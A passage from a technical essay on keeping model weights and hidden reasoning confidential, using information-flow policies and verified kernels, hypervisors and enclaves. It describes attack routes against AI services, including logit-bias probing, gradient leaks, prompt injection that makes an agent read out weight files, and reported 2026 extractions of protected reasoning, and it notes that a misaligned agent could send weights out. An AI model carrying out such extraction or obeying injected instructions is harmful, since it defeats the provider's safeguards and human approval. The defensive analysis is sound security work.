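**Embeddings.** An embedding is a vector that represents a text's meaning. If it were the same hidden vector *h* that feeds the last layer, it would remove the ambiguity that protects *W*. In the earlier five-token example, a customer who also received the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1) could look at the fourth token's logits, 4 and 7, and solve

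a + 2b = 4

3a + b = 7

The solution is (2, 1), which is the secret row. A separate embedding model avoids this but requires running a second model.

**Reasoning.** Anthropic has returned less detail in this field over time. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and Claude 4 models returned summaries. Today no setting returns the raw text, and recent models return an empty field unless the customer asks for a summary. Because a different model writes the summaries, each summary depends on two sets of weights, and a policy that mentions only one set omits what the summary releases about the other.

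An agent that works across several requests needs access to its earlier reasoning. Anthropic puts an encrypted copy of the full reasoning in the coded reference that distillers learned to replay, and OpenAI offers something similar to customers who don't want their conversations stored. Besides blocking edits to earlier messages, Anthropic now restricts references from four recent Claude models to the account that produced them or one linked to it. Storing the reasoning on the server would keep the ciphertext out of customers' hands, but the company would have to keep data that some customers want deleted.

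Customers pay for hidden reasoning, so they have a fair claim to know how many tokens it used. A count of up to 128,000 carries at most 17 bits per request. Rounding it up to the next hundred reduces this to just over 10 bits. If the bill uses the rounded count, the customer pays for at most 99 extra tokens.

OpenAI also reports how many prompt tokens came from a cache, a store of work done for earlier requests. The server can compute this number without using the weights, so the number can pass the plain two-run test. But if customers share a cache, the number may reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

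OpenAI has deprecated both its version fingerprint and the setting that let customers choose a seed. Customers still benefit from knowing when a model has changed. A provider could notify them by publishing a hash of the weights, a short code computed from the whole file, but a buyer of stolen weights could use the same hash to confirm that the copy is genuine. Staff can instead assign each version a label that doesn't depend on the weights.

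The Responses interface has 21 error codes, so each code returned carries at most 4.4 bits. Most codes depend only on the request, such as the code for an oversized image. A few, such as the code for breaches of biology policy, presumably depend on a model's output and belong on the list of releases. The free-text message accompanying each code is riskier, because a programmer may include internal values in it for debugging. Using fixed wording for each code prevents this. OpenAI also pads streamed replies with random characters by default, so that packet sizes reveal less. A policy must specify where these characters come from, because a compromised server could otherwise replace them with pieces of the weights.

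**Adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a customer trains on top of the base model. Suppose it adds a single list of numbers b to the output layer, one for each token, starting at zero. One training step on one example changes b by

c(y − p)

where p is the model's full list of probabilities, y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and c is a constant. A customer who downloads b can work out the ratios between the probabilities of all the other tokens, which is nearly as good as receiving 100,000 logprobs. Adapters deeper in the model reveal less directly, but the safe choice is to keep all of them on the server and treat replies from the tuned model as ordinary replies.

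**Activations and gradients.** An activation is an intermediate value from the forward pass, and a gradient measures how an output changes when an input or weight changes slightly. For the toy service with three secret weights, the gradient with respect to the input is (w₁, w₂, w₃), so one query reveals all three weights, which would otherwise take three queries. Direct access to internal vectors also let Zheng and colleagues extract a transformer layer.

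If the company refuses this access altogether, evaluators looking for hidden behaviour may not find it from replies alone. A sensible compromise is to let evaluators run their code inside the company's environment and take out results of a fixed size. A thousand 16-bit scores come to 2 kilobytes, so even if the code hid data in every score, it could not carry away much of a model.

### A sample policy

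The following policy is for a service that sells text from one model. The model reasons before it answers, but the customer sees only the answer.

1. For each accepted request, the server may send the answer, the reason it stopped, the token count rounded up to the next hundred, and the version label. A reference program defines the first three from the weights as loaded, the prompt, the length limit and a seed that the weights cannot influence.
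2. The reply goes only to the account that made the request. Customers choose the prompt and the length limit, and nothing else. Any change to this policy needs the approval of two named managers.
3. Only the release component may send data to customers.
4. It may send a reply only after it has confirmed the account, checked that the account has requests left in its quota, and recorded the request.
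5. Every accepted request must get its reply. A rejected request gets one of five fixed error codes, which the server chooses without using the weights.
6. Nothing else that the customer sees may depend on the weights.

In semi-formal notation, let w be the weights as loaded and v the version label. Request i comes from account aᵢ with prompt xᵢ, length limit mᵢ and seed rᵢ. The reference program Ref returns the text, stop reason and exact token count:

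(tᵢ, sᵢ, cᵢ) = Ref(w, xᵢ, mᵢ, rᵢ)

outᵢ(w) = (tᵢ, sᵢ, 100⌈cᵢ/100⌉, v)

The release rule is

**allow** outᵢ(w) **to** aᵢ **at** Release **when** valid(aᵢ) ∧ used(aᵢ) < quota(aᵢ) ∧ logged(i)

The lower limit is that the response to every accepted request i contains outᵢ(w). The upper limit applies to all pairs of weights w and w′, every list of requests and seeds, and every n:

if outᵢ(w) = outᵢ(w′) for every accepted i ≤ n, then viewₙ(w) = viewₙ(w′)

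Here viewₙ is everything the customer receives up to the end of the nth response, excluding arrival times, which need separate treatment. Checking every n, not just the end of the conversation, prevents the server from sending information about an answer before that answer is due. The quota counts requests because a quota based on exact token counts would reveal the unrounded counts when it ran out.

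Now suppose the company wants to support agents, and a developer adds one entry to the permitted output:

outᵢ(w) = (tᵢ, sᵢ, 100⌈cᵢ/100⌉, v, Enc(k, reasoningᵢ))

This policy doesn't protect the reasoning, even though the customer doesn't have the key k. The two runs being compared use the same key and encryption randomness, so they produce the same ciphertext only if the model wrote the same reasoning in both. When the reasoning differs, the upper limit no longer restricts anything. A server that sent the plain reasoning next to the encrypted copy would still provably satisfy the policy. Sabelfeld and Sands explain that, in general, permitting any reversible function of a secret permits the secret itself.

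To fix this, the policy writer should remove the ciphertext from outᵢ and pad it to a fixed length. The upper limit should then use the two-run test for observers with limited computing power, which tolerates differences between ciphertexts. Sending the reasoning unencrypted would violate this version of the limit, because anyone can tell two different texts apart.

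## When the attacker writes the prompts

The upper limit in the sample policy holds for every list of requests. But the requests determine what the policy permits, and the customer who writes them may be the attacker. So the specification must also limit a customer's control over what the server releases.

Zdancewic and Myers proposed a property for this purpose in 2001, called robust declassification. It compares a passive attacker, who only watches a system, with an active attacker, who also changes part of it. The system is robust if the active attacker learns no more than the passive one. It may still release secrets, but attackers can't affect what it releases or whether it does so. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, extended the idea from abstract state machines to programs. Their first example is essentially

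if x then release z

where z is secret. An attacker who can set x decides whether z comes out. An attacker who can't set x but can copy some other secret into z decides what comes out. If the attacker can do neither, the release is robust, and a reviewer only has to check what the program releases when nobody is attacking it.

### Two labels for every piece of data

To check robustness, Myers and colleagues give each piece of data one label for confidentiality and one for integrity, meaning whether the attacker could have influenced it. On a weight server, the four combinations might look like this:

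| | Attacker cannot change it | Attacker can change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker can read it** | Version label | Prompt |
| **Attacker cannot read it** | Weights | Encrypted reasoning that the customer stores and sends back |

The combinations form a lattice, an ordering that shows where data may go without special permission. Public data may flow into secret places, and trusted data into untrusted places, but not the reverse. Public, trusted data can therefore go anywhere, while secret, untrusted data has to stay in places that are both secret and untrusted. The exceptions are declassification, which makes secret data public, and endorsement, which makes untrusted data trusted.

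A compiler can use these labels to check a program without running it. It also labels each line with what influenced the decision to reach that line. It accepts a release only if the attacker could have influenced neither the value nor the decision to release it. An earlier rule by Zdancewic checks only the decision, so it accepts a program in which the attacker chooses which of two secrets to copy into y and a later line always releases y. A weight server would have this flaw if a request could change which model's weights the release component used.

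Myers and colleagues prove that every program that passes their checks is robust, though only against attackers who ignore timing and don't notice whether the program finishes. For attacks a and a′ and secrets w and w′, the property is roughly

if view(w, a) = view(w′, a) then view(w, a′) = view(w′, a′)

In words, if one attack can't distinguish two secrets, no other attack can either.

The threshold server fails this test. A customer who sends x = 3 gets a no whether w is 4 or 5, but a customer who sends x = 4 gets a yes if w is 4 and a no if w is 5. Language models fail for the same reason, since two models may give identical replies to one prompt and different replies to the next. A robust weight server could publish its model's answers to questions the company picked, but it couldn't take questions from customers.

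### Endorsing the prompt

Myers and colleagues recognised that strict robustness excludes many reasonable programs. One of their examples is a shop that sells two pieces of information and lets the buyer choose between them. Another is the game Battleship, in which a player has to reveal whether the square the opponent names contains a ship. The opponent may choose the square but must not be able to make the program reveal the rest of the board.

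To allow this, the programmer endorses the opponent's move, which marks it as acceptable whatever it turns out to be. Attackers can't endorse anything, and they must not influence the decision to endorse. The resulting property, qualified robustness, treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything and compares the sets of runs that are then possible.

If a weight server endorses the prompt, which is the obvious step, qualified robustness provides almost no protection for the weights. On the threshold server, if x could be any number, any two values of w already allow different sets of runs, because some x separates them. The property restricts only pairs of secrets that at least one attack can't distinguish, and no two values of w form such a pair. A programmer could add a line that prints w whenever the customer sets a debug flag, and the server would still satisfy the definition. Conditional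 noninterference had the same problem in the version that compared only models with the same answers to all queries.

Myers and colleagues give a similar example, in which one release hides another, and leave a stronger definition to future work. Their compiler check is stricter than the definition and would reject the debug line, because an untrusted flag decides whether it runs. Qualified robustness is still useful for secrets that the permitted answers don't depend on. Suppose the server also holds u, the threshold of an unreleased product. Two runs with the same w but different values of u look alike under an ordinary attack, so the property requires them to look alike under every attack.

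### Inputs that the sender cannot read

Endorsement can also go wrong when the person who supplies a value doesn't know what it contains. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) illustrates this with a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob send bids to an auctioneer they both trust. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but the labels let him submit the formula "Alice's bid plus 1". The auctioneer endorses the result as Bob's bid, and Bob wins with the lowest bid that beats Alice's. The program passes the checks for robust declassification because both bids count as trusted by the time the auctioneer reveals them.

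Their remedy is transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse a value only if whoever supplied the value could have read it. Nonmalleable information flow combines this rule with robust declassification. The term "nonmalleable" comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one without reading either.

An ordinary prompt passes the new rule because customers can read what they type, but the encrypted reasoning that an agent's developer sends back with the next request fails it. If the server treats that reasoning as ordinary customer input, a customer can make the model process text that the customer isn't allowed to see.

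The original definition of nonmalleable information flow compares four runs at a time and needs special treatment for attackers who don't make full use of their powers. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) replaces it with a simpler one, under which a program is secure if attackers who can "maul" data gain no advantage over attackers who can't. Mauling means changing untrusted data in a way that depends on other data, which may be secret. Kanniwadi and Myers checked their results with the Rocq proof assistant.

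In *The Duality of Information Flow*, Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich (2026) return to comparing two runs, using types that record both what each result depends on and what it must not depend on. They use these annotations to build robust forms of release and endorsement, and they prove full noninterference for the whole system, with the proof checked in Lean. A model's replies still depend on its weights, so someone has to decide which results the program should release. One of the paper's examples uses the types to stop untrusted input from reaching a neural network, which a server that takes prompts from the public can't do.

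### A property that a weight server can meet

Kanniwadi and Myers also prove that, in programs that pass their checks, a powerful attacker can do no more than a weak one who interacts with the program only at its declassifications and endorsements. This result suggests a better specification for weight servers, in which the customer chooses the input but trusted configuration alone determines which function the server applies, which fields it returns and how often it answers. This property has no established name, but "fixed-function release" describes it.

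Let c be the configuration, which the company sets before any customer connects. It defines a function F that returns only the permitted fields, and a quota. An ideal server takes a prompt xᵢ, returns F(w, xᵢ, rᵢ) for the seed rᵢ, and stops at the quota. The real server satisfies fixed-function release if, for every customer strategy A, there is a limited strategy A′ such that for all weights w and seeds r

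view(server(c, w, r), A) = output(ideal(c, w, r), A′)

The attacker A can send malformed requests and use unusual settings. A′ can only submit prompts to the ideal server, at most as many as the real server accepted from A, and must then write out everything A saw. A′ isn't given the weights w in advance, and it must run in a feasible amount of time. The property is close to information-preserving refinement with a query limit, but it also requires that the customer cannot influence the configuration.

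The debug flag now causes a failure, as it should. A customer who sets the flag and sends x = 3 sees w printed, while A′ receives only a "no" and can't tell 4 from 5.

The main weakness is that a careless writer can define F too broadly. If F accepts a program as input and runs it on the weights, a customer can download the weights while the server still satisfies the property. Settings should therefore count as configuration unless the policy lists them as inputs, and each listed setting needs its own justification. A length limit is easy to justify because it can only cut the reply short and change the stop reason and token count.

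A prompt to a language model can act like a program, because it can instruct the model to translate, summarise or repeat any other text the model has been given. The customer therefore has a lot of influence over what F does with that text, even if F's code never changes. The safest rule is probably to give the model only text that the customer is allowed to read.

### Three designs

The plain text service in the sample policy meets the property if the server follows the policy exactly, because customers set only the prompt and the length limit. If the service sends hard prompts to a larger model, F must include the rule for choosing the model, and the policy must list both sets of weights.

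The quota is the weakest part because one customer can open many accounts, as distillers have shown. Like the earlier properties, this one permits distillation.

**A service with logprobs and logit bias.** Suppose F returns only the highest-scoring token, and two models choose the same token for every prompt. For one prompt, their logits are

(1, 2, 3, 4, −1) and (2, 2, 3, 4, −1)

Both models reply with the fourth token. A customer who can add a bias of 2.5 to the first token raises its score to 3.5 in the first model and 4.5 in the second, so only the second model changes its reply. A′ can't reproduce this difference with any number of ordinary prompts, and the server fails.

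The company could make the server meet the specification by listing the bias as an input, but that would permit the attack on the last layer. It would be better for the company to set any bias itself. A choice between no logprobs and one rounded logprob is easier to defend, because the policy can list both options and reviewers can assume that every attacker picks the more revealing one.

An agent's model decides which tools to run, and the prompt influences that decision. If one of the tools can open the weight files, a customer may be able to get the agent to read out part of them. The server would then return weights instead of text computed from them. The customer would choose the function, the fields and, by repeating the request, the amount returned. The attacker doesn't have to be a customer, because an instruction hidden in a web page can have the same effect when the agent reads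 the page, which is called prompt injection.

An agent that serves the public doesn't need to read weight files, so the best solution is to give its tools no way to reach them. Agents that help staff maintain the servers are harder to isolate, and information-flow control may help there. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a command shell, described in *FLOWSH*, that labels the data an agent reads. Once a command has read a secret file, the shell treats everything the command writes or sends as secret too. It saves the labels with the files, so they still apply in later sessions. If a file change or network request would break the policy, the shell holds it back until a person approves it.

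No attack got past the shell in 19 prompt-injection cases, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection. Compared with a permissive sandbox that required approval for anything it couldn't guarantee was safe, the shell reduced approval requests per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on office-style tasks and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. But the agent completed 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks, respectively. Fewer requests should make each one more meaningful, since users approve about 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's coding tool, according to company figures cited by Kim and colleagues.

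The policy needs changes before it can protect weights. Kim and colleagues describe a rule that lets data leave if either the recipient may read it or only trusted inputs influenced the decision to send it, which they equate with robust declassification. They assume that the model is trustworthy. Under this rule, an agent with trusted instructions could send the weights to anyone, whether by mistake or because the model was misaligned. For weight files, the rule should always require an authorised recipient. Kim and colleagues also rely on the user to approve exceptions, so a public service would have to label the customer's prompt as untrusted and send approval requests to its own staff.

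Even then, the labels would cover only data the agent reads, not the weights that produce its replies. If the weights counted as an input, every reply would be labeled secret and the shell would block them all. Ordinary replies therefore still need a release component with its own specification.

### Two leaks of hidden reasoning

In two incidents at OpenAI in 2026, customers influenced a release in ways the company didn't intend and obtained full reasoning traces. OpenAI calls these traces protected reasoning and meant to withhold them.

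OpenAI disclosed the first case on 30 September. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company saw low-level activity from 1 July, then 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI but published no technical evidence. It also said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

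OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the operators got the contents of the withheld reasoning field back as ordinary answer text, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database. This violated the condition that configuration alone decides which fields come back. The underlying mistake was an endorsement that wasn't transparent, because the server accepted protected reasoning from one conversation as input to another, even though the customer supplying it couldn't read it. OpenAI has since fixed this bug.

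The 4,000 users averaged four prompts each over the two days, so a per-account quota would not have stopped them. OpenAI also banned accounts, tightened sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring.

The second case became public in October. OpenAI's compaction feature compresses a long conversation into an encrypted item that the customer can't read. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Xint used compaction to recover raw reasoning from one of OpenAI's frontier models, at every reasoning-effort setting it tested. Xint found the flaw in August. It said OpenAI deployed a fix on 23 October and paid a $6,000 bounty. Xint didn't report training a model on the recovered reasoning, so the case doesn't show how much a distiller would have gained from it.

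The condition that failed this time concerns which function the server applies. OpenAI had added protections in August, after researchers reported a related weakness in its models and those of Anthropic and Google. Xint said those protections did not cover compaction, a second function that took the same secret as input. Customers could use it to get around OpenAI's restriction on the first. If the restriction had been a label on the reasoning, as in Kim and colleagues' shell, the compacted item would have inherited it. A compiler check would probably have flagged the missing rule as soon as someone added the feature.

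OpenAI described its broader defences on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O’Shei (2026) summarises the main changes in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. The interface now ties protected reasoning to the messages that came before it, and drops the reasoning if anyone edits those messages. This removes much of the customer's control. A proof could cover this rule, because ordinary code can check whether the messages have changed. Like Anthropic's block on such edits, the change also affects honest software that trims old messages. Other software now scans the text that the model sends to tools, where reasoning could also escape.

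The model still has to read its earlier reasoning to continue a task, and an attacker can use the next prompt to ask it to repeat what it read. Whether it refuses depends on its training, and there is no known way to prove that it always will. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, about 32 of the 16,000 prompts sent on those two days in July would still have worked.

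## Proving confidentiality for kernels, hypervisors and enclaves

No one can yet prove what a model will refuse, but most of the other code on a weight server is easier to reason about. It allocates memory, starts programs and copies data, and researchers have been proving confidentiality for code like this for more than a decade, mostly in kernels, hypervisors and enclave monitors. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the memory and hardware that other programs use. A hypervisor divides one computer into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. An enclave is a protected program whose memory even the operating system can't read, and a monitor is the software that sets enclaves up.

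### The proof on a toy machine

Most of these proofs begin with a state machine, which describes every state the system can be in and every step it can take. Suppose a weight server and a neighbour take turns on one processor. The state consists of the server's secret w, the neighbour's private memory n, a register r that the running program can read, and the current position in a fixed cycle:

1. The server copies w into r.
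2. The kernel sets r to 0 and hands the processor to the neighbour.
3. The neighbour copies r into n.
4. The kernel hands the processor back to the server.

An indistinguishability relation, written s ~ t, defines when states s and t look the same to the neighbour. Here, the two states must have the same position in the cycle, the same n and, while the neighbour has the processor, the same r.

The two-run test requires that two machines that start out looking alike go on looking alike. Runs can be any length, so nobody can check them one by one. An unwinding argument checks single steps instead:

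if s ~ t, then next(s) ~ next(t)

If every step passes, the two machines look alike to the neighbour after one step, therefore after two, and so on. For example, if w is 2 on one machine and 5 on the other, step 1 makes r different, but the neighbour can't read r yet. Step 2 sets r to zero on both. Step 3 copies the same number into n on both, and step 4 changes nothing that the neighbour can see.

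If the programmer forgets to clear r, the check fails at step 2, because the neighbour can now read a 2 in r on one machine and a 5 on the other. Leaving r out of the relation wouldn't hide this bug, because two states with different values of r would then count as alike, and step 3 would turn them into states with different values of n. But if the model itself omits r, the proof succeeds even though the real machine leaks.

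A server that answers customers needs a weaker condition at the step that releases a reply. The two runs have to match after that step only if the permitted reply was the same in both.

### seL4 and the trouble with refinement

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved confidentiality for a working kernel with 8,830 lines of C. seL4 can divide a machine into partitions, and a policy lists which partitions may send information to which others. The theorem is a form of intransitive noninterference. For each partition p, the unwinding condition is roughly this:

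if s and t look alike to p and to the scheduler, and the running partition has the same contents in both whenever it may send to p, then next(s) and next(t) look alike to p

The researchers proved this for a 4,970-line specification of the kernel, written for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and not for the C code itself. An earlier project had already proved that the code refines the specification, meaning that the code never does anything the specification doesn't allow:

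behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

Working with the specification cut the effort by about a factor of ten, according to the researchers' estimate.

Ordinary refinement preserves facts about single runs, such as "the kernel never writes to page 7", but it can destroy confidentiality. Suppose the specification lets the kernel answer a request for memory with either page 0 or page 1. Both answers are possible whatever w is, so a definition of confidentiality that compares the sets of possible answers accepts this specification. An implementation could hand out page 0 when w is even and page 1 when w is odd. The refinement proof still succeeds because the specification allows each answer, yet the page number reveals the lowest bit of w. This is called a refinement attack, but it can also happen by accident, since real memory allocators often choose a page according to what other programs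 have done.

seL4's definition prevents this by requiring every possible outcome of one run to look the same as every possible outcome of the other. The specification with two pages fails, because one run may return page 0 and the other page 1. A specification that passes also protects any code that refines it, because the code's outcomes are a subset of outcomes that all look alike.

The disadvantage is that the specification must not leave open any choice that programs can see. Removing these choices took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, compared with about 26 for the security proofs. The earlier proof that the C code refines the specification had taken about 25 person-years.

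The C code needed no changes apart from a new scheduler and one minor simplification. But the proof exposed leaks in the interface that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so the effect of deleting a reference can show whether another partition still holds one. Interrupts, which devices use to signal the kernel, could also carry information between partitions. The researchers dealt with both problems by restricting how seL4 may be set up. Whoever configures the system must store a spare copy of each shared reference where no partition can delete it, and disable all interrupts except the timer's. Drivers then have to check repeatedly whether a device has finished.

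The theorem assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and 450 lines of assembly are correct. It covers a single processor and excludes direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write main memory without going through the processor. Murray and colleagues also warn about hardware the model leaves out. If someone moved seL4 to a chip with extra registers and forgot to clear them between partitions, the proof might still hold, as it would for the toy machine when its model omits r.

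### Enclaves, virtual machines and circuits

seL4's partitions can be completely isolated, but a weight server has to release something. Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues (2014), in *Ironclad Apps*, verified a complete set of software for services in this position, including the kernel, drivers, cryptography and four applications. Secrets can affect an application's outputs only through declassifications that its specification lists. One application is a notary that signs documents with a secret key. Its signatures have to depend on the key, much as a model's replies have to depend on its weights.

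*Komodo* (Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) describes an enclave monitor written in verified Arm assembly, and its proof makes the same kind of exception. The observer is an operating system working with a malicious enclave. Four axioms permit small releases of information, such as an enclave's return value or the type of event that stopped it, and each axiom applies only at certain steps. For instance, when an enclave calls the monitor, register R0 holds the number of the call, so the proof may treat R0 as public. After an interrupt, R0 could hold a secret, so the axiom doesn't apply.

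Komodo's proof must also account for unverified enclave programs. It models each run of such a program as an unknown function of a seed and everything the program can see, so two runs with the same seed and visible data give the same result. A proof about a weight server could treat the inference software the same way and still establish properties of the code around it.

Before the verified monitor, the same team had written an unverified one with about 650 lines of C and 300 of assembly. Despite its small size, the formal work exposed critical security bugs in it. One function took two memory pages and checked that both were free, but not that they were different. Running the verified version revealed more bugs, all in code the team had trusted or in behaviour the specification barely covered. Some were caused by missing instructions that force the processor to finish earlier operations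 before it continues.

Adding dynamic memory management took six person-months, of which updating the noninterference proofs took only three person-weeks. Ferraiuolo and colleagues note that, despite the proof, their prototype was not secure against a malicious operating system, because the Raspberry Pi they tested it on could not isolate memory.

Other projects have extended these methods to more processors and more realistic hypervisors, and in one case down to the circuit.

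| System | What the proof establishes | Code it covers | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel (2018) | Noninterference, mostly checked by an automatic solver | Two small operating systems, plus the specification of an avionics interface | Start-up code and a single-core processor |
| SeKVM (2021) | Virtual machines' data stays hidden from each other and from most of the hypervisor | A core of under 4,000 lines, separated from Linux's KVM hypervisor | Hardware and start-up code |
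| Arm confidential computing (2022) | Protected virtual machines keep their data from the hypervisor | An early version of the firmware that manages them | Hardware |
| VeriSMo (2024) | Secure information flow and confidentiality inside an encrypted virtual machine | A security module written in Rust for AMD processors | AMD's hardware and firmware, and the Rust compiler |
| Parfait (2024) | The device leaks nothing beyond what a 40-line specification allows | 2,300 lines of code and 13,500 lines of circuit description | Physical effects outside the digital signals |

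Nickel helps find leaks in the design of an interface before anyone writes the code. A typical leak comes from numbering new processes in order. A program that starts two processes and gets the numbers 41 and 45 can tell that other programs started three in between. A weight server that numbers its requests in order would reveal how busy it is in the same way.

The SeKVM proof had to account for data that a virtual machine releases on purpose. It uses "data oracles", which replace the released data with values from an outside list shared by the two runs being compared. The released data then can't make the runs differ, so any remaining difference is a leak. The same method would suit a weight server's replies well, though someone would still have to show separately that the replies were permitted.

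Athalye and colleagues' work on information-preserving refinement uses the Parfait framework and its predecessor, Knox. Their definition avoids the problem with the two pages because it requires an emulator to reproduce the page numbers without access to w. The 40-line specification in the table describes a device that signs certificates. A system can therefore be proved all the way down to the circuit, but this device is tiny compared with a graphics processor.

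Outsiders who want to verify a commercial chip usually have to model it from its documentation. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) does this for AMD's encrypted virtual machines, whose documentation describes protective mechanisms but gives no formal guarantees. Such a model can reveal a mistake in the design, but it can't show that the chip follows the design.

### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

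The closest commercial precedent for a verified weight server is the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. AWS announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026 on all machines with its Graviton5 processor, where it is always on.

Amazon made the proof manageable by splitting its existing hypervisor in two. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the older Nitro Hypervisor also contained business logic and device drivers, and was not designed for verification. It still controls which virtual machines start and how much memory each one gets, but it can no longer access their data directly. It must send requests to the much smaller isolation engine, which checks each one before acting.

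The engine's main tool is a set of tables that translate a virtual machine's memory addresses into real ones (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). A virtual machine can't reach a page of memory that isn't in its tables. Before the hypervisor gives a page to a new customer, the engine wipes the page, which corresponds to clearing r on the toy machine.

Amazon's engineers wrote the engine in μRust, a restricted form of the programming language Rust without features that make programs hard to reason about, such as choosing at run time which version of a function to call. Each function has a contract stating what must be true before the function runs and what will be true afterwards. For example, if the engine receives a request to switch on a virtual processor that is already running, the contract requires it to return the error "AlreadyOn" and change nothing else. Forbidding other changes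 matters for security because it rules out unlisted side effects. The proofs also show that every verified function finishes and never crashes.

The contracts alone don't prove confidentiality, so the engineers connected them by refinement to a simpler state machine, in which each request from the hypervisor is a single step. They then proved that each step preserves indistinguishability, meaning that if an observer can't tell two states apart before the step, the observer can't tell them apart afterward. Amazon Science illustrates the idea with a program that sets a public register to 1 depending on the value in a private register. The program never copies the private value, but anyone who sees the public register can infer something about it.

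The published theorem contains an exception like the ones a weight server needs. In the talk *Nitro Isolation Engine: Formally Verifying a Production Hypervisor*, Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) describe confidentiality as indistinguishability preservation "up to permitted declassification flows". Some information has to leave a virtual machine because the hypervisor must know what a request is to act on it. The theorem's protection depends on which flows are permitted, so a customer who relies on it should read the list of those flows as carefully as the theorem.

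The models and proofs come to about 330,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL, up from about 260,000 when AWS announced the engine. They include a description of the Graviton5 processor as well as the code and its specification. NWQuantum's *Isabelle/HOL*, a repost of an article by Amazon, reports that an ordinary laptop could check a 250,000-line version in half an hour. The article also describes how the team turned specifications into runnable code and used it to test whether the real system behaved like the model. Such testing helps with the kind of error that the Komodo team found in its trusted code.

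Graviton5 has 192 cores, so several may call the engine at once. Mulligan reports that the team used two other tools, Iris and Verus, to prove that the locks coordinating the cores are correct. Someone presumably still has to check that those results match what the Isabelle proof assumes.

The proof doesn't cover the whole engine. Mulligan's announcement claimed correctness "for all operations", but the later talk gives a narrower list. It includes the main requests for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility functions, and part of the code that handles failed memory accesses. Two important parts remained unproved:

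- **PCI device management**, which controls the connection between a virtual machine and devices such as accelerators.
- **The virtual interrupt controller**, which delivers interrupts to virtual machines. In seL4, interrupts were one of the features that leaked, so this is a likely place for problems.

Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, and refers readers to a white paper for details. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. Until they do, outsiders can check the shared tools, which AWS has published as the AutoCorrode library, but not whether the engine's specification captures what customers need.

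### The accelerator gap

Every system described so far runs on an ordinary processor or a small custom circuit. But a large model's weights are on accelerators most of the time, and few of the assumptions behind these proofs hold there.

seL4's theorem excludes DMA, but accelerators rely on DMA to exchange data with the host. An IOMMU, a piece of hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, can limit the danger, but then the proof has to cover the code that configures it. Komodo's processor model leaves out input and output devices, floating-point numbers and vector registers. That was reasonable for a monitor that never uses them, but a forward pass consists largely of floating-point arithmetic on vectors. In Nitro's case, the code that manages the connection to an accelerator is on the list of parts not yet proved.

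Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, treats proof and design as different kinds of assurance. The slides on the Isolation Engine claim a mathematical proof that virtual machines are isolated from each other. Another slide says that AWS enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators "by design". That design may well be good, but a buyer who wants to protect model weights shouldn't assume that the 330,000 lines of proof apply to it.

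An accelerator has its own memory, scheduler and firmware. The next job may be able to read data that the previous one left in memory, which is the same danger as seL4's forgotten registers on a much larger scale. Ruling this out requires a formal model that includes every place where the chip can keep data. As far as is publicly known, no manufacturer has released such a model for a current accelerator.

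The amount of code is a further obstacle. seL4's original correctness proof took about 25 person-years for 8,830 lines, and at that rate a driver with a million lines would take about 2,800 person-years. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs should greatly reduce this figure, and the seL4 rate is probably already a poor guide to the effort a new project would take. But these systems can't make up for a missing description of the hardware, because a proof that relies on a wrong description of the chip is worth little.

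The numerical kernels, which are the small programs that do the matrix arithmetic on an accelerator, have a problem of their own. (They have nothing to do with operating-system kernels.) Floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. With 32-bit numbers,

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

because the spacing between neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ is 8, and the added 1 disappears. An accelerator divides a long sum among many processing units, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on how many requests it is handling. A specification that accepts any order leaves open a choice that customers can sometimes see, as the two memory pages did. Malicious code could pick the order according to the weights. Fixing the order closes this leak but usually makes the server slower.

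### Proving the whole path or only the exit

One option is to verify everything between the customer's request and the reply, including the driver, the firmware and the numerical kernels. The theorem would then establish the full upper limit from the sample policy, under which customers see the permitted reply and nothing else that depends on the weights. It would also guarantee that each reply is the one the reference program computes, so replies could not contain hidden data.

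The other option is an output gate, a small verified program on an ordinary processor that all data must pass through before it leaves. Everything behind the gate may be unverified or even hostile. Let u be whatever the inference software passes to the gate, and suppose that customers send the same requests in both runs. The gate needs two properties:

if u = u′, then view = view′

number of possible views ≤ 2ᴮ

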